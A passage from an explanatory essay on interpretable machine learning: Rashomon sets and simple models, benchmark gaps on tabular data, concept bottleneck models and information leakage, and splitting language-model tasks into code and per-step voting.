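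One of the ten was an explainable boosting machine, or EBM. It gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + terms for selected pairs of inputs

A doctor can use the curve for age, for example, to see how much each age adds to the score. TabICL was at the opaque end. It is a neural network pretrained on huge numbers of artificial tables, and it can make predictions from a new table without further training.

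The team scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who had a heart attack above one who did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | All 39 inputs | 37 inputs | 15 self-reported inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a linear model) | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 0.8192 |
| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 0.8225 |
| TabICL | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 0.8222 |

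With 37 inputs, TabICL ranked one more pair of people correctly in every thousand than the EBM did. The EBM scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

The two inputs missing from the middle column are a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, and a chest scan. People often have these because of heart trouble, so a model that uses them is partly given the answer. The choice of inputs mattered more than ten times as much as the choice of model. Removing these two lowered every model's score by about 0.05, while the best and worst of the ten models differed by only 0.0045.

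At a single cut-off, the EBM detected 75% of the women's heart attacks and 89% of the men's. The team edited its curves and reduced the average gap from 13 percentage points to one. Setting separate cut-offs for men and women worked about as well, and builders can do that with an opaque model too. The readable model was more useful for finding the cause. A four-point gap remained after the team removed sex as an input, because other inputs partly stood in for it. The team could see which ones in the model's pair terms.

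The study is good evidence that an interpretable model can match nine others on this task. But the task has limited practical use, because the survey recorded past heart attacks that people had survived, and a clinic would want to predict future ones.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO asked competition entrants to build an opaque model that predicted who would default on a loan, and then to explain the model. Rudin reports that interpretable models also did just as well on this data. Her team won a prize with one that, like the EBM, adds up separate contributions.

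### The Rashomon set

Models as different as these tie surprisingly often. The statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to this in 2001 and called it the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains every model in a family F whose loss is within a small margin ε of the best:

R(F, ε) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + ε }

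L(f) is the average loss of model f on the training data, for example its error rate, and f̂ is the model with the lowest loss. If the best model is wrong 33% of the time and ε is 0.01, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 34% of the time. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the family that belongs to the set.

Rudin's argument is that the more good models there are, the more likely it is that one of them is simple. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, begin with an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of the family. If a share r of the family is good and the sample contains m models, the chance that at least one simple model is good is about

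1 − (1 − r)ᵐ

With 500 simple models and r = 1%, the chance is over 99%. With r = 0.01%, it is only 5%.

Simple models aren't a random sample. If risk is high for both the very young and the very old, every straight line will fit badly, however many good curves there are. A second theorem instead assumes that every good complex model has a simple model within a distance δ of it, and that the loss changes smoothly, so that similar models have similar losses. The Rashomon set then contains at least as many simple models as the number of separate balls of radius δ that fit inside it.

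So the proof is conditional, and its first condition includes much of what the builder wants to find out. Semenova and colleagues concede that most of the conditions are hard to check in practice. They suggest an indirect check, which is to compare several standard methods on the data. If the methods do about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a simple model is worth searching for. The heart-attack data fit this pattern. But the check can mislead, because several large neural networks may do equally well at reading handwriting when no rule list is nearly as accurate.

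### What noise has to do with it

Noise here means that the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. For example, two people with the same age and criminal record may leave prison on the same day, and only one finds a job. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in four steps that noise leads to simple models that do well.

Noise makes a model's results more variable. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases, and someone flips 20% of the labels at random. The model is now wrong in 26% of cases (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), and the variance of a single result, which is the error rate times one minus the error rate, rises from 0.09 to 0.19. With more variance, the model with the best training score is more likely to have scored well by luck and to do worse on new data. Builders who check their models on new data notice the drop and switch to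 a simpler family of models. A larger share of the models in that family are good, so an even simpler model may also work.

Semenova and colleagues proved only parts of this argument mathematically. They proved the first step for several kinds of noise. For the second, they proved that an upper limit on the gap between training and test error rises with the variance, but the gap itself may not grow. They supported the third with experiments in which adding noise led the usual selection procedure to pick shallower decision trees. They proved the fourth for decision trees under certain assumptions, and measurements on 19 datasets were consistent with this. They acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets depends mostly on experiments.

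The argument fails when there is no noise and the true rule is complicated, a case that *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) mentions. Suppose the task is to tell whether an odd number of 20 switches are on. Changing any one switch changes the answer, so a decision tree that asks about one switch at a time needs a separate branch for each of the 1,048,576 possible settings. But one line of ordinary code can count the switches that are on and always give the right answer. Whether a simple solution exists therefore depends partly on which kinds of solution the builder considers.

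When data is noisy, a simple model can match a complex one and still be inaccurate, because the noise limits the complex model too. A rule list that is wrong a third of the time still needs a person or a guard to check it, even if everyone who uses it understands it.

### The claim in 2026

Rudin restated her case in a conference keynote in April 2026. According to INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), she said that where outcomes are uncertain, institutions have no justification for using opaque models by default when interpretable ones do just as well. In 2018 she had instead described the cases that favour interpretable models as those with structured data in which each input is meaningful. The two descriptions usually, but not always, apply to the same problems.

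Her main medical example, predicting breast cancer from mammograms, falls under only the newer one, because mammograms are made of pixels but whether a particular woman will develop cancer is uncertain. An opaque model could predict the cancer years in advance. Rudin's team discovered that the model relied heavily on differences between the left and right breasts. They replaced its opaque components with an explicit comparison of the two sides, and the simpler model did nearly as well. INFORMS gives no figures for the difference in accuracy.

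Rudin also recalled her work for New York's power grid, where her team had to predict which manholes would catch fire or explode. She wrote in 2018 that the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. But when the team used models that the grid's engineers could read, the engineers spotted mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions considerably. In such a project, a readable model can end up more accurate than an opaque one, though a benchmark with fixed data would not show this improvement.

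### Images, sound and free text

Unlike an answer in the heart survey, a single pixel means nothing by itself. If someone places a prescription a millimetre further to the left on the scanner, the figure 5 falls on different pixels, and a rule about any particular pixel stops working. A single measurement in a sound recording is just as uninformative. Words do have meanings, but a rule that searches medical notes for "stroke" will also find "no history of stroke".

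In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) accepts that enormously complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language processing. She attributes their success to the lack of noise, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Near-perfect accuracy is therefore possible, and there is no good reason to accept a model that falls short of it.

She still thinks builders can make image models more interpretable. One network she describes identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph, such as the head or throat, with parts of training photographs. So far such networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were made from. But a neural network still calculates the similarities, so a user can see which two throats it matched but not what made them similar. Other designs first predict concepts that people have named, but those concepts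 can leave out relevant information.

### How large the gaps are on tables

*TabArena* (2025), the main public comparison of models for data in tables, ranks models on 51 datasets. Its Elo ratings reflect how often one model beats another. LightGBM is a boosted-tree method: it builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It scored 1,532, and tuned linear models scored 919. That 613-point lead implies that LightGBM would beat the linear models on about 97% of datasets.

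Elo ratings barely reflect the size of each win. A model that lost every contest by 0.001, the margin by which the EBM lost to TabICL, would have a very low rating. *TabArena* therefore also reports how much lower the best method's error is than each model's, averaged over the datasets. It was 30.6% lower than the linear models' error and 8.3% lower than LightGBM's, which suggests that LightGBM's error is roughly a quarter lower than the linear models'. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record results, explains that "error" has three meanings here. The benchmark calculates it from AUROC for yes-or-no questions and uses other measures for questions with several answers and for predicting quantities.

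By late 2026 pretrained models had taken the top places. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report on one group of them, ranks LimiX-2-1016 first with a score of 1,998 and Kumo-Tabular second with 1,971. Linear models have fallen only slightly further behind. In the results in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the best method's error is about 34% lower than that of linear models, compared with about 31% in 2025.

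A gap of a third is large, but Rudin considers plain linear models too weak to represent interpretable models as a group. In a linear model, every extra year of age changes the predicted risk by the same amount, but the actual risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. She makes a similar complaint about CART, a decision-tree method from 1984 that chooses its questions one at a time. Modern programs search for the best small tree as a whole.

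*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) tested stronger interpretable models on 40 datasets, 16 of them synthetic. The last column below compares each model's error (1 − AUROC) with the EBM's.

| Model | Type | Mean AUROC | Extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | Added curves | 0.9188 | – |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 0.9174 | 2% |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 0.9168 | 2% |
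| RuleFit | Weighted rules | 0.9118 | 9% |
| IAIML-R | Compact interpretable model | 0.9105 | 10% |
| IAIML-A | Compact interpretable model | 0.9048 | 17% |

On these datasets, the EBM did no worse than boosted trees on average, while the compact models lost between 0.6 and 1.4 points of AUROC. How much accuracy an interpretable model loses therefore depends on how simple it has to be. An EBM can have dozens of curves and many pair terms. A person can inspect each of them but may not be able to keep track of the whole model, as Lipton warned about long rule lists.

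The comparison also leaves out the pretrained models that now lead *TabArena*, so it can't show how far the EBM trails the best available models. In the heart study, the EBM scored within 0.001 of a pretrained model, but that study used only one dataset and an earlier pretrained model. Until somebody tests EBMs against the newest pretrained models on many datasets, builders should measure this gap on their own data.

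### Choosing a model for one component

Splitting a task changes what the simple model has to do. No rule list could judge a dose from a photograph of a prescription, but in the prescription checker only the recogniser works from the photograph. The later components receive inputs with clear meanings, and simple models do best on such inputs, provided the earlier components have passed on everything the later ones need.

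The builder can then decide separately for each component, and can start by measuring the accuracy gap between opaque and interpretable models on that component's task. This requires training several interpretable models and a strong opaque one. Even if the builder hopes never to use the opaque model, it gives an idea of how much accuracy is achievable. Rudin recommends opaque models for this purpose. She has also suggested requiring organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

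The builder should decide beforehand how large a performance gap between the interpretable model and a more complex one is acceptable, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues did when they set a margin of 0.005. If the interpretable model falls short, improving its inputs may help more than switching to a complex model.

Suppose the pharmacy is choosing a component to identify the drug. One candidate is the exact lookup, which finds a name only if the spelling is right. The other is a neural network that also recognises misspelt names. The builder runs both on the same 10,000 slips, using text from the actual recogniser. The network alone is right on b = 230 slips and the lookup alone on c = 30. The gap is

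(b − c) / n = 200 / 10,000 = 2 percentage points

with a standard error of

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 0.16 percentage points

The network is clearly more accurate, by somewhere between 1.7 and 2.3 points.

Next the builder runs the whole checker with each candidate in place to measure its effect on the final output. Suppose this gives the following results.

| Out of 10,000 slips | Exact lookup | Neural network |
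|---|---|---|
| Right drug | 9,700 | 9,900 |
| "No match", so a pharmacist reads the slip | 295 | 40 |
| Wrong drug, but the limit check stops the slip | 3 | 36 |
| Wrong drug, and the slip passes | 2 | 24 |

The lookup makes three times as many errors as the network on its own task, but nearly all of them are harmless because it usually returns no match. The network more often picks a similar name, and 24 slips pass after being checked against the wrong drug's limits, compared with two for the lookup. With the lookup, pharmacists have to read 222 more slips, which takes under four hours at a minute each. Most pharmacies would probably choose the lookup.

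The result could easily go the other way. If the lookup found no match for a third of the slips, pharmacists would be doing much of the checker's work, and the network would be worth having. The builder could then add a guard, such as a rule that accepts a misspelt name only if it is one letter away from a drug on the list and at least three letters away from every other. For the recogniser, the first measurement is probably enough to decide, because a readable model of handwriting would misread too many slips to be useful.

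The second measurement depends on the other components in the system, so the builder has to repeat it whenever one of them changes, for example after installing a better recogniser or widening the range of permitted doses.

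## Does a readable interface lose information?

Even when an image task needs opaque networks, a builder can split it so that people can read what passes between the two halves. One network turns the image into a labelled drawing or a list of named features, and a second model makes its decision from that alone. The second model can't recover anything the readable step leaves out, a result known as the data processing inequality. Researchers have measured how much this loss reduces performance in practice, and have found that some readable steps pass on more information than they appear to.

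### A tissue map of the eye

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system from DeepMind, Moorfields Eye Hospital and University College London that recommends how urgently an eye patient needs a specialist. It works from optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which use near-infrared light to build a three-dimensional image of the retina.

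The first network draws a tissue map by assigning each point of the scan to one of 15 classes, which cover healthy tissue, signs of disease and flaws in the image. The second network takes the map and gives a probability for each of several diagnoses. It also recommends urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only.

To train the first network, people marked the tissues by hand in 877 scans, usually in about three of each scan's 128 slices. The trained network then mapped 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients. The second network learned from those maps, each paired with the referral the patient should have had.

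Parts of many scans are ambiguous, so the team trained five copies of the first network, each of which draws its own map. The maps differ only where the image is unclear, which shows a clinician the doubtful regions.

The team tested the system on 997 other patients, using their later medical records to establish the right referral. Four retina specialists and four optometrists judged the same scans. The system was wrong for 5.5% of patients. The best two specialists were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%, which is not significantly different, and the other six experts did significantly worse. When the experts also had a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes, five of the eight did about as well as the system. The system never recommended observation alone for a patient who needed urgent referral.

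To test whether the map lost information, the team also trained a network to predict the referral directly from the scan. Both systems were wrong for 5.5% of patients. The map therefore kept nearly everything this decision needed, though the test couldn't detect a small loss. With 997 patients, any error rate between 3.9% and 7.3% would have been statistically indistinguishable from 5.5%.

### Replacing only the first network

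The team then tried the system on scans of 116 patients from another manufacturer's machine, and it got 46.6% of the referrals wrong. The maps showed that this happened because the first network had labelled unfamiliar-looking structures as extra layers of retina, and its five copies gave very different labels.

People marked tissues in 152 scans from the new machine, and the team retrained the first network on scans from both machines, leaving the second network unchanged. The error rate fell from 46.6% to 3.4%, or 4 patients out of 116. With so few patients, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, but the improvement is far too large to be chance. On 61 scans from a third machine, retraining with only six extra marked scans reduced the error rate from 16.4% to 9.8%.

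The second network could still use what it had learned about disease from nearly 15,000 scans, because a tissue map means the same thing whichever machine took the scan. The repair worked because it restored the kind of map that network had trained on. By contrast, the "improved" disparity model that made car and pedestrian detectors worse had changed the pattern of errors they received. The comparison with the end-to-end network used the first machine, so it doesn't measure how much labelling the split saved on the second.

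Only the interface in this system is readable. A clinician can compare the map with the scan, but the second network is as opaque as the first, so nobody can follow how it gets from a map to "urgent". De Fauw and colleagues also warn that a map with one label per point may leave out information that other diagnoses need. They suggest adding more channels, such as one for inflammation.

Later retinal studies suggest that the form of the readable step matters. *The Classification of Common Macular Diseases Using Deep Learning* compared networks given plain OCT scans with networks given scans already divided into layers. Dividing the scans first seemed to help, but outlining the layers worked better than filling each with a single colour, which discarded detail. *Automated FAZ segmentation and diabetic retinopathy classification using OCTA images* isolated the patch without blood vessels at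 the centre of the retina. A network given only that patch separated healthy eyes from diabetic ones perfectly, but its AUROC was only 0.82 to 0.87 when it also had to separate two stages of the disease.

Some newer work starts from a large pretrained model instead. In *Fine Tuning RETFound with Clinically Guided Foveal ROI for Automated DRIL Classification*, Chakrapani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) adapted RETFound, a model pretrained on retinal images, to detect disorganised layers in the retina. They used clinical knowledge to choose which region of the scan to use. A doctor can therefore see where the evidence came from, but learns less than from a tissue map.

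### Named concepts instead of a map

A readable step can also be a list of named features, which researchers call concepts. In a concept bottleneck model, the first stage estimates from an image whether each concept is present, and the second stage predicts the answer from those estimates. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the idea on knee x-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour.

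They compared three ways of training. In independent training, the second stage learns from concept values that people have supplied. In sequential training, it learns from the finished first stage's estimates. In joint training, both stages learn together by minimising

Σ [ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ) ]

The first term is the error in the final answer y, and the second is the error in the concepts c. The builder sets λ to control how much the concept error counts. If λ is zero, the result is an ordinary end-to-end model.

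| Model | Knee severity: typical error on a scale of 0 to 3 | Birds: wrong species | Birds on unfamiliar backgrounds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |

Using the concepts did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, probably because radiologists use the same features to decide the grade. On the bird task, the independent model's error rate was 6.5 percentage points higher than the standard network's, but the joint model's was only 2.4 points higher. Koh and colleagues note that joint training may modify the concepts to suit the final task. That improves accuracy, but a modified concept may no longer match its name.

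For the last column, the team pasted each species onto one kind of background during training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The concept models relied on the background less than the standard network did, because many species share a wing colour, so the same concept appeared against many backgrounds.

A person can also correct a concept and let the second stage recalculate the answer. In a simulation, correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The correct values came from radiologists' existing records, so the simulation doesn't show how much a doctor at work would improve the result. The independent model did best once all ten concepts were correct, since its second stage had trained on correct values.

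One joint model got slightly worse when the team corrected its concepts. Its training had put little weight on getting the concepts right (λ = 0.01).

### How hidden information gets into a concept

A model like that one has leakage, meaning its concept values carry information beyond what their names describe. The first stage usually outputs a number such as 0.83 rather than a plain yes or no, and the second stage can use the exact number.

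Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed this with handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but they had removed every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were therefore always false, and a second stage that used only this information could do no better than guess. The actual second stage was right 69% of the time, because the first stage's estimate that a digit was a 4 still varied with the digit's shape, and the second stage learned to use this variation. Joint training didn't cause this, since the first stage had finished training before the second began.

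A second experiment left out a concept that the task needed. The model had to predict whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but it had named concepts for only the first two. A model given only the true signs of those two numbers scored an AUROC of 0.875, which is the best possible score because the answer depends on the third number when the first two have opposite signs. The jointly trained model scored 0.999. Information about the third number must have been hidden in the values for the other two, and each of those values predicted the third number's sign fairly well.

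Neither result breaks the information-loss inequality, because the numbers that reached the second stage contained more than their labels suggested.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts. The model may then learn to encode signs of spread in the value for tumour grade. If a doctor corrects a wrong grade, the correction also erases that hidden information, and the recommendation changes for a reason unrelated to the grade.

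### How researchers measure leakage

High accuracy doesn't rule out leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models to classify images of simple shapes, and both scored 100% on the concepts and on the final answer. When they replaced the estimated concepts with the correct ones, one model still scored 100%, but the other fell to about 33%. Its estimates had counted as accurate because they were all on the right side of 0.5, but the second stage relied on their exact values.

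This replacement test works in only one direction. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, a sharp drop shows leakage once the builder has allowed for a second stage too simple for the task, but the absence of a drop doesn't show that there is none. Parisini and colleagues therefore propose a direct measure for each concept:

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

I(ĉ; y) is the information that the estimated concept gives about the answer, I(c; y) is the information that the true concept gives, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. Suppose the answer is equally likely to be yes or no, so H(y) is one bit. If the true concept provides 0.2 bits and the estimate provides 0.5, the score is 0.3. A second score measures how much extra information the concepts carry about one another.

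The correlation between CTL and the damage found by the replacement test ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight datasets. An older score correlated less strongly on most of them, and not at all on skin lesions. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes another information-based measure, tested mainly on artificial data. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares how well the learned and the true concepts predict the answer, starting with the concepts that should matter least.

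Parisini and colleagues found several causes of leakage in their experiments. One was putting too little weight on the concepts during training. Leaving out concepts that the task needed increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a second stage that was too simple for the task increased it in seven of nine. The last result is a problem for builders who prefer simple models, because if a linear formula can't express how the concepts combine, joint training may compensate by distorting the concepts. The formula will then look clear, but its inputs will no longer mean what they seem to.

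Leakage also increases when each concept has more room to hold information. Concept embedding models represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number. Removing up to 90% of the concepts left these models' accuracy on the bird photographs essentially unchanged, so most of the information they used can't have come from the named features. Parisini and colleagues think such models may be unsuitable for high-risk decisions.

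Even a low leakage score needs checking. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports CTL scores of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.108 for a probabilistic one. A fourth design, ECBM, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. These figures come from one training run per design.

### Whether to remove it

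The obvious way to prevent leakage is to round each estimate to yes or no before passing it to the second stage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on tasks whose concepts were unrelated to the answer. Exact estimates gave high accuracy, which could only have come from leakage, and rounding brought accuracy back to about 50%.

Rounding also discards uncertainty. If the first stage gives a bone spur a 55% probability, the second stage should receive that information. To address this, the 2022 paper's method produces several slightly different sets of estimates, rounds each set, and averages the results. De Fauw and colleagues' five maps serve a similar purpose, since each map assigns one label to each point and the differences between maps indicate the uncertainty.

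Mahinpei and colleagues found that rounding doesn't fully solve the problem either, because even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together reveal a surprising amount about an image. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls rounding an ad hoc fix. It frames the problem in terms of two requirements from information theory, that a representation should keep all the information about its concept and contain nothing else.

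Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that removing all leakage is the wrong goal because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. For example, a model without the concept "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles unless the missing information gets through another way. He calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly to corrections, and he proposes training the model to give the right answer when all its concepts are set to their correct values. He was also the lead author of the paper that introduced concept embedding models, which leak by design.

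His argument is sound for a builder who mainly wants accuracy and the ability to correct the model, but weaker for one who wants to know why the model gave its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete. That seems wrong if the second stage receives only rounded concepts, because anyone with the same list of concepts can reproduce its answer, even if the answer is inaccurate. He also accepts that leakage can make corrections much less reliable when conditions change, which is when a safety engineer most needs them.

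Parisini and colleagues advise builders to begin by training several second stages on the true concepts. If even a complex one isn't accurate enough, the list of concepts is incomplete, and the builder should add more or give up on this approach for the task.

### A separate network for each concept

In *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models* (2024), Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues went further and trained a separate network for each concept. Their system recognises German traffic signs from 43 concepts, such as a round shape, a red border or the number 5. A table lists which concepts each sign has, and the system picks the sign whose row is closest to the networks' outputs, so this last step needs no training.

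This let the team look for dangerous confusions before training any networks, by counting the features on which each pair of signs differed. The yield sign, a white triangle with a red border, differed from most warning signs only in having no symbol, so a system that missed the symbol on a warning sign would report "yield". The team split "triangular" into "pointing up" and "pointing down", which increased the difference from one feature to three. After that, missing the symbol alone could no longer turn a warning sign into a yield sign, although the system might not identify which warning it was. When the team deliberately introduced errors into the features, recognition of the yield sign declined much less than it had before the split.

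"Pedestrians" and "children crossing" still differed by only one feature. The team left them alone, because confusing those two is unlikely to be dangerous.

The system identified 96.0% of signs when each output was rounded to yes or no, and 97.7% when it used the exact outputs. Heidemann and colleagues didn't test for leakage, but it probably doesn't explain this gain, because a second stage has to learn how to use hidden information and this one only compares outputs with a fixed table. The exact outputs more likely helped by indicating each network's confidence.

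The team could also repair one network at a time. They retrained four of the weakest on pictures of African, Arabic and Belgian signs, using only the collections that contained each network's feature. A single network for all signs would have needed a combined dataset with matching categories. The network for the exclamation mark improved from 91.1% to 95.5%, but the whole system's accuracy rose only from 97.7% to 97.8%. Builders could also set stricter targets for features whose errors are more dangerous. This suits the repeated rounds of evaluation and improvement expected under ISO/PAS 8800.

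The paper gives no result for a single end-to-end network, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by using separate networks. Traffic signs are also an unusually easy case, because their designers gave each one a fixed set of features. Each network is still opaque. Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, examined which parts of an image affected a model's concepts and found that those parts didn't correspond to anything meaningful. A network named "red border" may be responding to something else that usually appears with a red border.

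### Testing whether the readable step is faithful

A readable step is faithful if the second stage bases its decision only on what a person would read there. This is most likely when people can check each value against the image, the values cover what the task needs, and the first stage never trains on the final answer. The tissue map meets these conditions fairly well for referrals. A step may look faithful without being so if joint training puts little weight on the concepts, each concept name stands for a vector, or the image can affect the answer by another route.

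The most useful test is to give the second stage only the information the reader gets. The builder rounds every value to match the words on the screen, removes any other path from the image to the second stage, retrains that stage on the rounded values and measures accuracy again. If accuracy doesn't drop, the readable content is enough for the task, and the builder can use the rounded version. If it drops, the original system was using something the reader couldn't see, which may have been leakage or uncertainty about the values. Passing on several rounded versions helps to tell which, because it restores much of the uncertainty. The builder should also check the values on unusual images, since this test can't reveal a concept whose name doesn't match what it measures.

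The prescription checker passes this test by design, because its grammar receives only a line of text that a pharmacist could read too. But that line leaves out the recogniser's uncertainty. If the recogniser can't distinguish 500 mg from 300 mg, it still passes on only one reading. The builder could have it pass on both, and have the checker send the slip to a pharmacist whenever the doses differ. That would catch some of the misreadings that the limit check can't.

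## Does splitting the work make language-model systems more reliable?

In the prescription checker, only the recogniser is a learned model. Many builders now start with a large language model that could attempt a whole job in one call. People use "decomposition" for two ways of splitting that job. One moves part of the job from the model to deterministic code, which the builder can understand. The other leaves the whole job with the model but splits it into many small calls, each as opaque as one large call would have been.

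### Giving part of the task to code

Gowda (2026), in *Decompose, Don't Expand*, measured the effect of adding code to a 3D editor that carries out written requests. For "make the chair legs red", the editor has to find the legs, choose the operation (recolour) and extract the value (red). Some requests combine several operations, which the editor must separate, and others ask it to name an unlabelled part.

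Gowda tested nine models on 88 cases and trained none of them for the task. Five were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, with between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters. The other four were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. At first each model did the whole task, with the available parts and operations listed in its prompt. Then code took over finding the parts, choosing the operation and separating combined requests, and the model handled only ambiguous cases. The table shows results for the smallest model and the highest-scoring one.

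| Sub-task | Cases | Qwen 0.5B alone | Qwen 0.5B with code | Fable 5.1 alone | Fable 5.1 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the operation | 22 | 9% | 86% | 100% | 86% |
| Find the parts | 22 | 5% | 91% | 68% | 91% |
| Extract the values | 22 | 68% | 86% | 95% | 91% |
| Separate combined requests | 13 | 0% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Name an unlabelled part | 9 | 67% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Overall | 88 | 27% | 85% | 89% | 90% |

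The nine models' overall scores ranged from 27% to 89% without the code and from 85% to 90% with it. Without the code, the smallest model failed mainly because it couldn't write a valid operation, which happened in 51 of the 88 cases. With the code, this never happened, and a full run took 11 seconds instead of 92.

Fable 5.1 gained only one case overall. It gained five on finding the parts, but lost three on choosing the operation and one on extracting values.

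All nine models scored 86% on choosing the operation once the code did it, although six of them had scored 95% or 100% alone. Gowda calls this levelling "parity by construction". If H is the code and x the request, the result is

y = H(x)

which has no term for the model. Changing the model therefore can't change the result, but the result can still be wrong. The code's mistakes set a ceiling that no better model can raise.

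A builder with a strong model might do better to use code only for finding the parts. With the better of the two scores on each sub-task, Fable 5.1 would get 83 of the 88 cases right, or 94%. Gowda didn't test that combination, and picking the best scores after seeing the results overstates how well it would do on new requests.

Another advantage of code, even where it is less accurate, is that it fails on the same requests every time, so the builder can find the faulty rule and correct it for every model at once. When Gowda repeated the test with the two smallest models, their scores with the code in place didn't vary at all.

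Tidier output doesn't explain the gain. Gowda also had four of the models answer in a strictly enforced format, without the code, and all four scored one to seven points lower than when they had the same information and could write freely.

### When a task can be split this way

Gowda gives three conditions for handing a sub-task to code. Every object must have a fixed name, somebody must be able to list all the objects, and every operation must either succeed completely or fail cleanly. The system also needs a limited set of operations with defined input types, so that software can check what the model proposes. Databases, file systems and web pages with labelled elements meet these conditions, but photographs don't because the objects in them have no names until somebody assigns them.

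In the prescription checker, the drug list and the limit check meet them too, but the handwritten slip doesn't.

The code depends on names that people have to create and keep up to date, and Gowda considers this work the method's real drawback. Naming unlabelled parts, which the code can't do, was also the only sub-task in the experiment that still clearly favoured larger models.

The method also assumes that the request contains the information the code needs, that the code is correct, that the code passes on every fixed fact the model needs, and that the final check applies its rules properly. Gowda doesn't prove any of these assumptions. A rule can also be too rigid. For instance, a table that identifies a character's bones by name fails if the designer used other names.

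Gowda acknowledges that the evidence comes from one kind of task, with only 9 to 22 cases for each sub-task, and that most of the Claude figures come from a single run. The editor and the test cases are his own. His other examples, such as transferring recorded movement to a new character, are illustrations without measurements. The results are good evidence that code can make a weak model usable on a well-labelled task, but a gain of one case out of 88 is too small to show that it makes a strong model more accurate.

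### One step per call

When a task is split into small calls, the model still decides every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tests an extreme version of this approach, a system called MAKER, on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

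By the product rule for chains, a model that is right 99% of the time has practically no chance of getting through a million moves. It would make about 10,000 mistakes. MAKER therefore uses a separate call for each move and repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability p, and all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, the chance that the right answer wins is

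1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

When p is 0.99, the odds in favour of the right answer are 99 to 1. Each extra vote in the required lead multiplies those odds by 99, so a lead of two gives 9,801 to 1 and a lead of three gives 970,299 to 1. The chance of completing the puzzle is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power of 1,048,575, the number of steps.

| Required lead, k | Chance that a step goes wrong | Expected wrong steps in the puzzle | Chance of no errors |
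|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Requiring a lead of four votes takes about four calls per step on average, or 4.3 million calls for the whole puzzle. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more voting.

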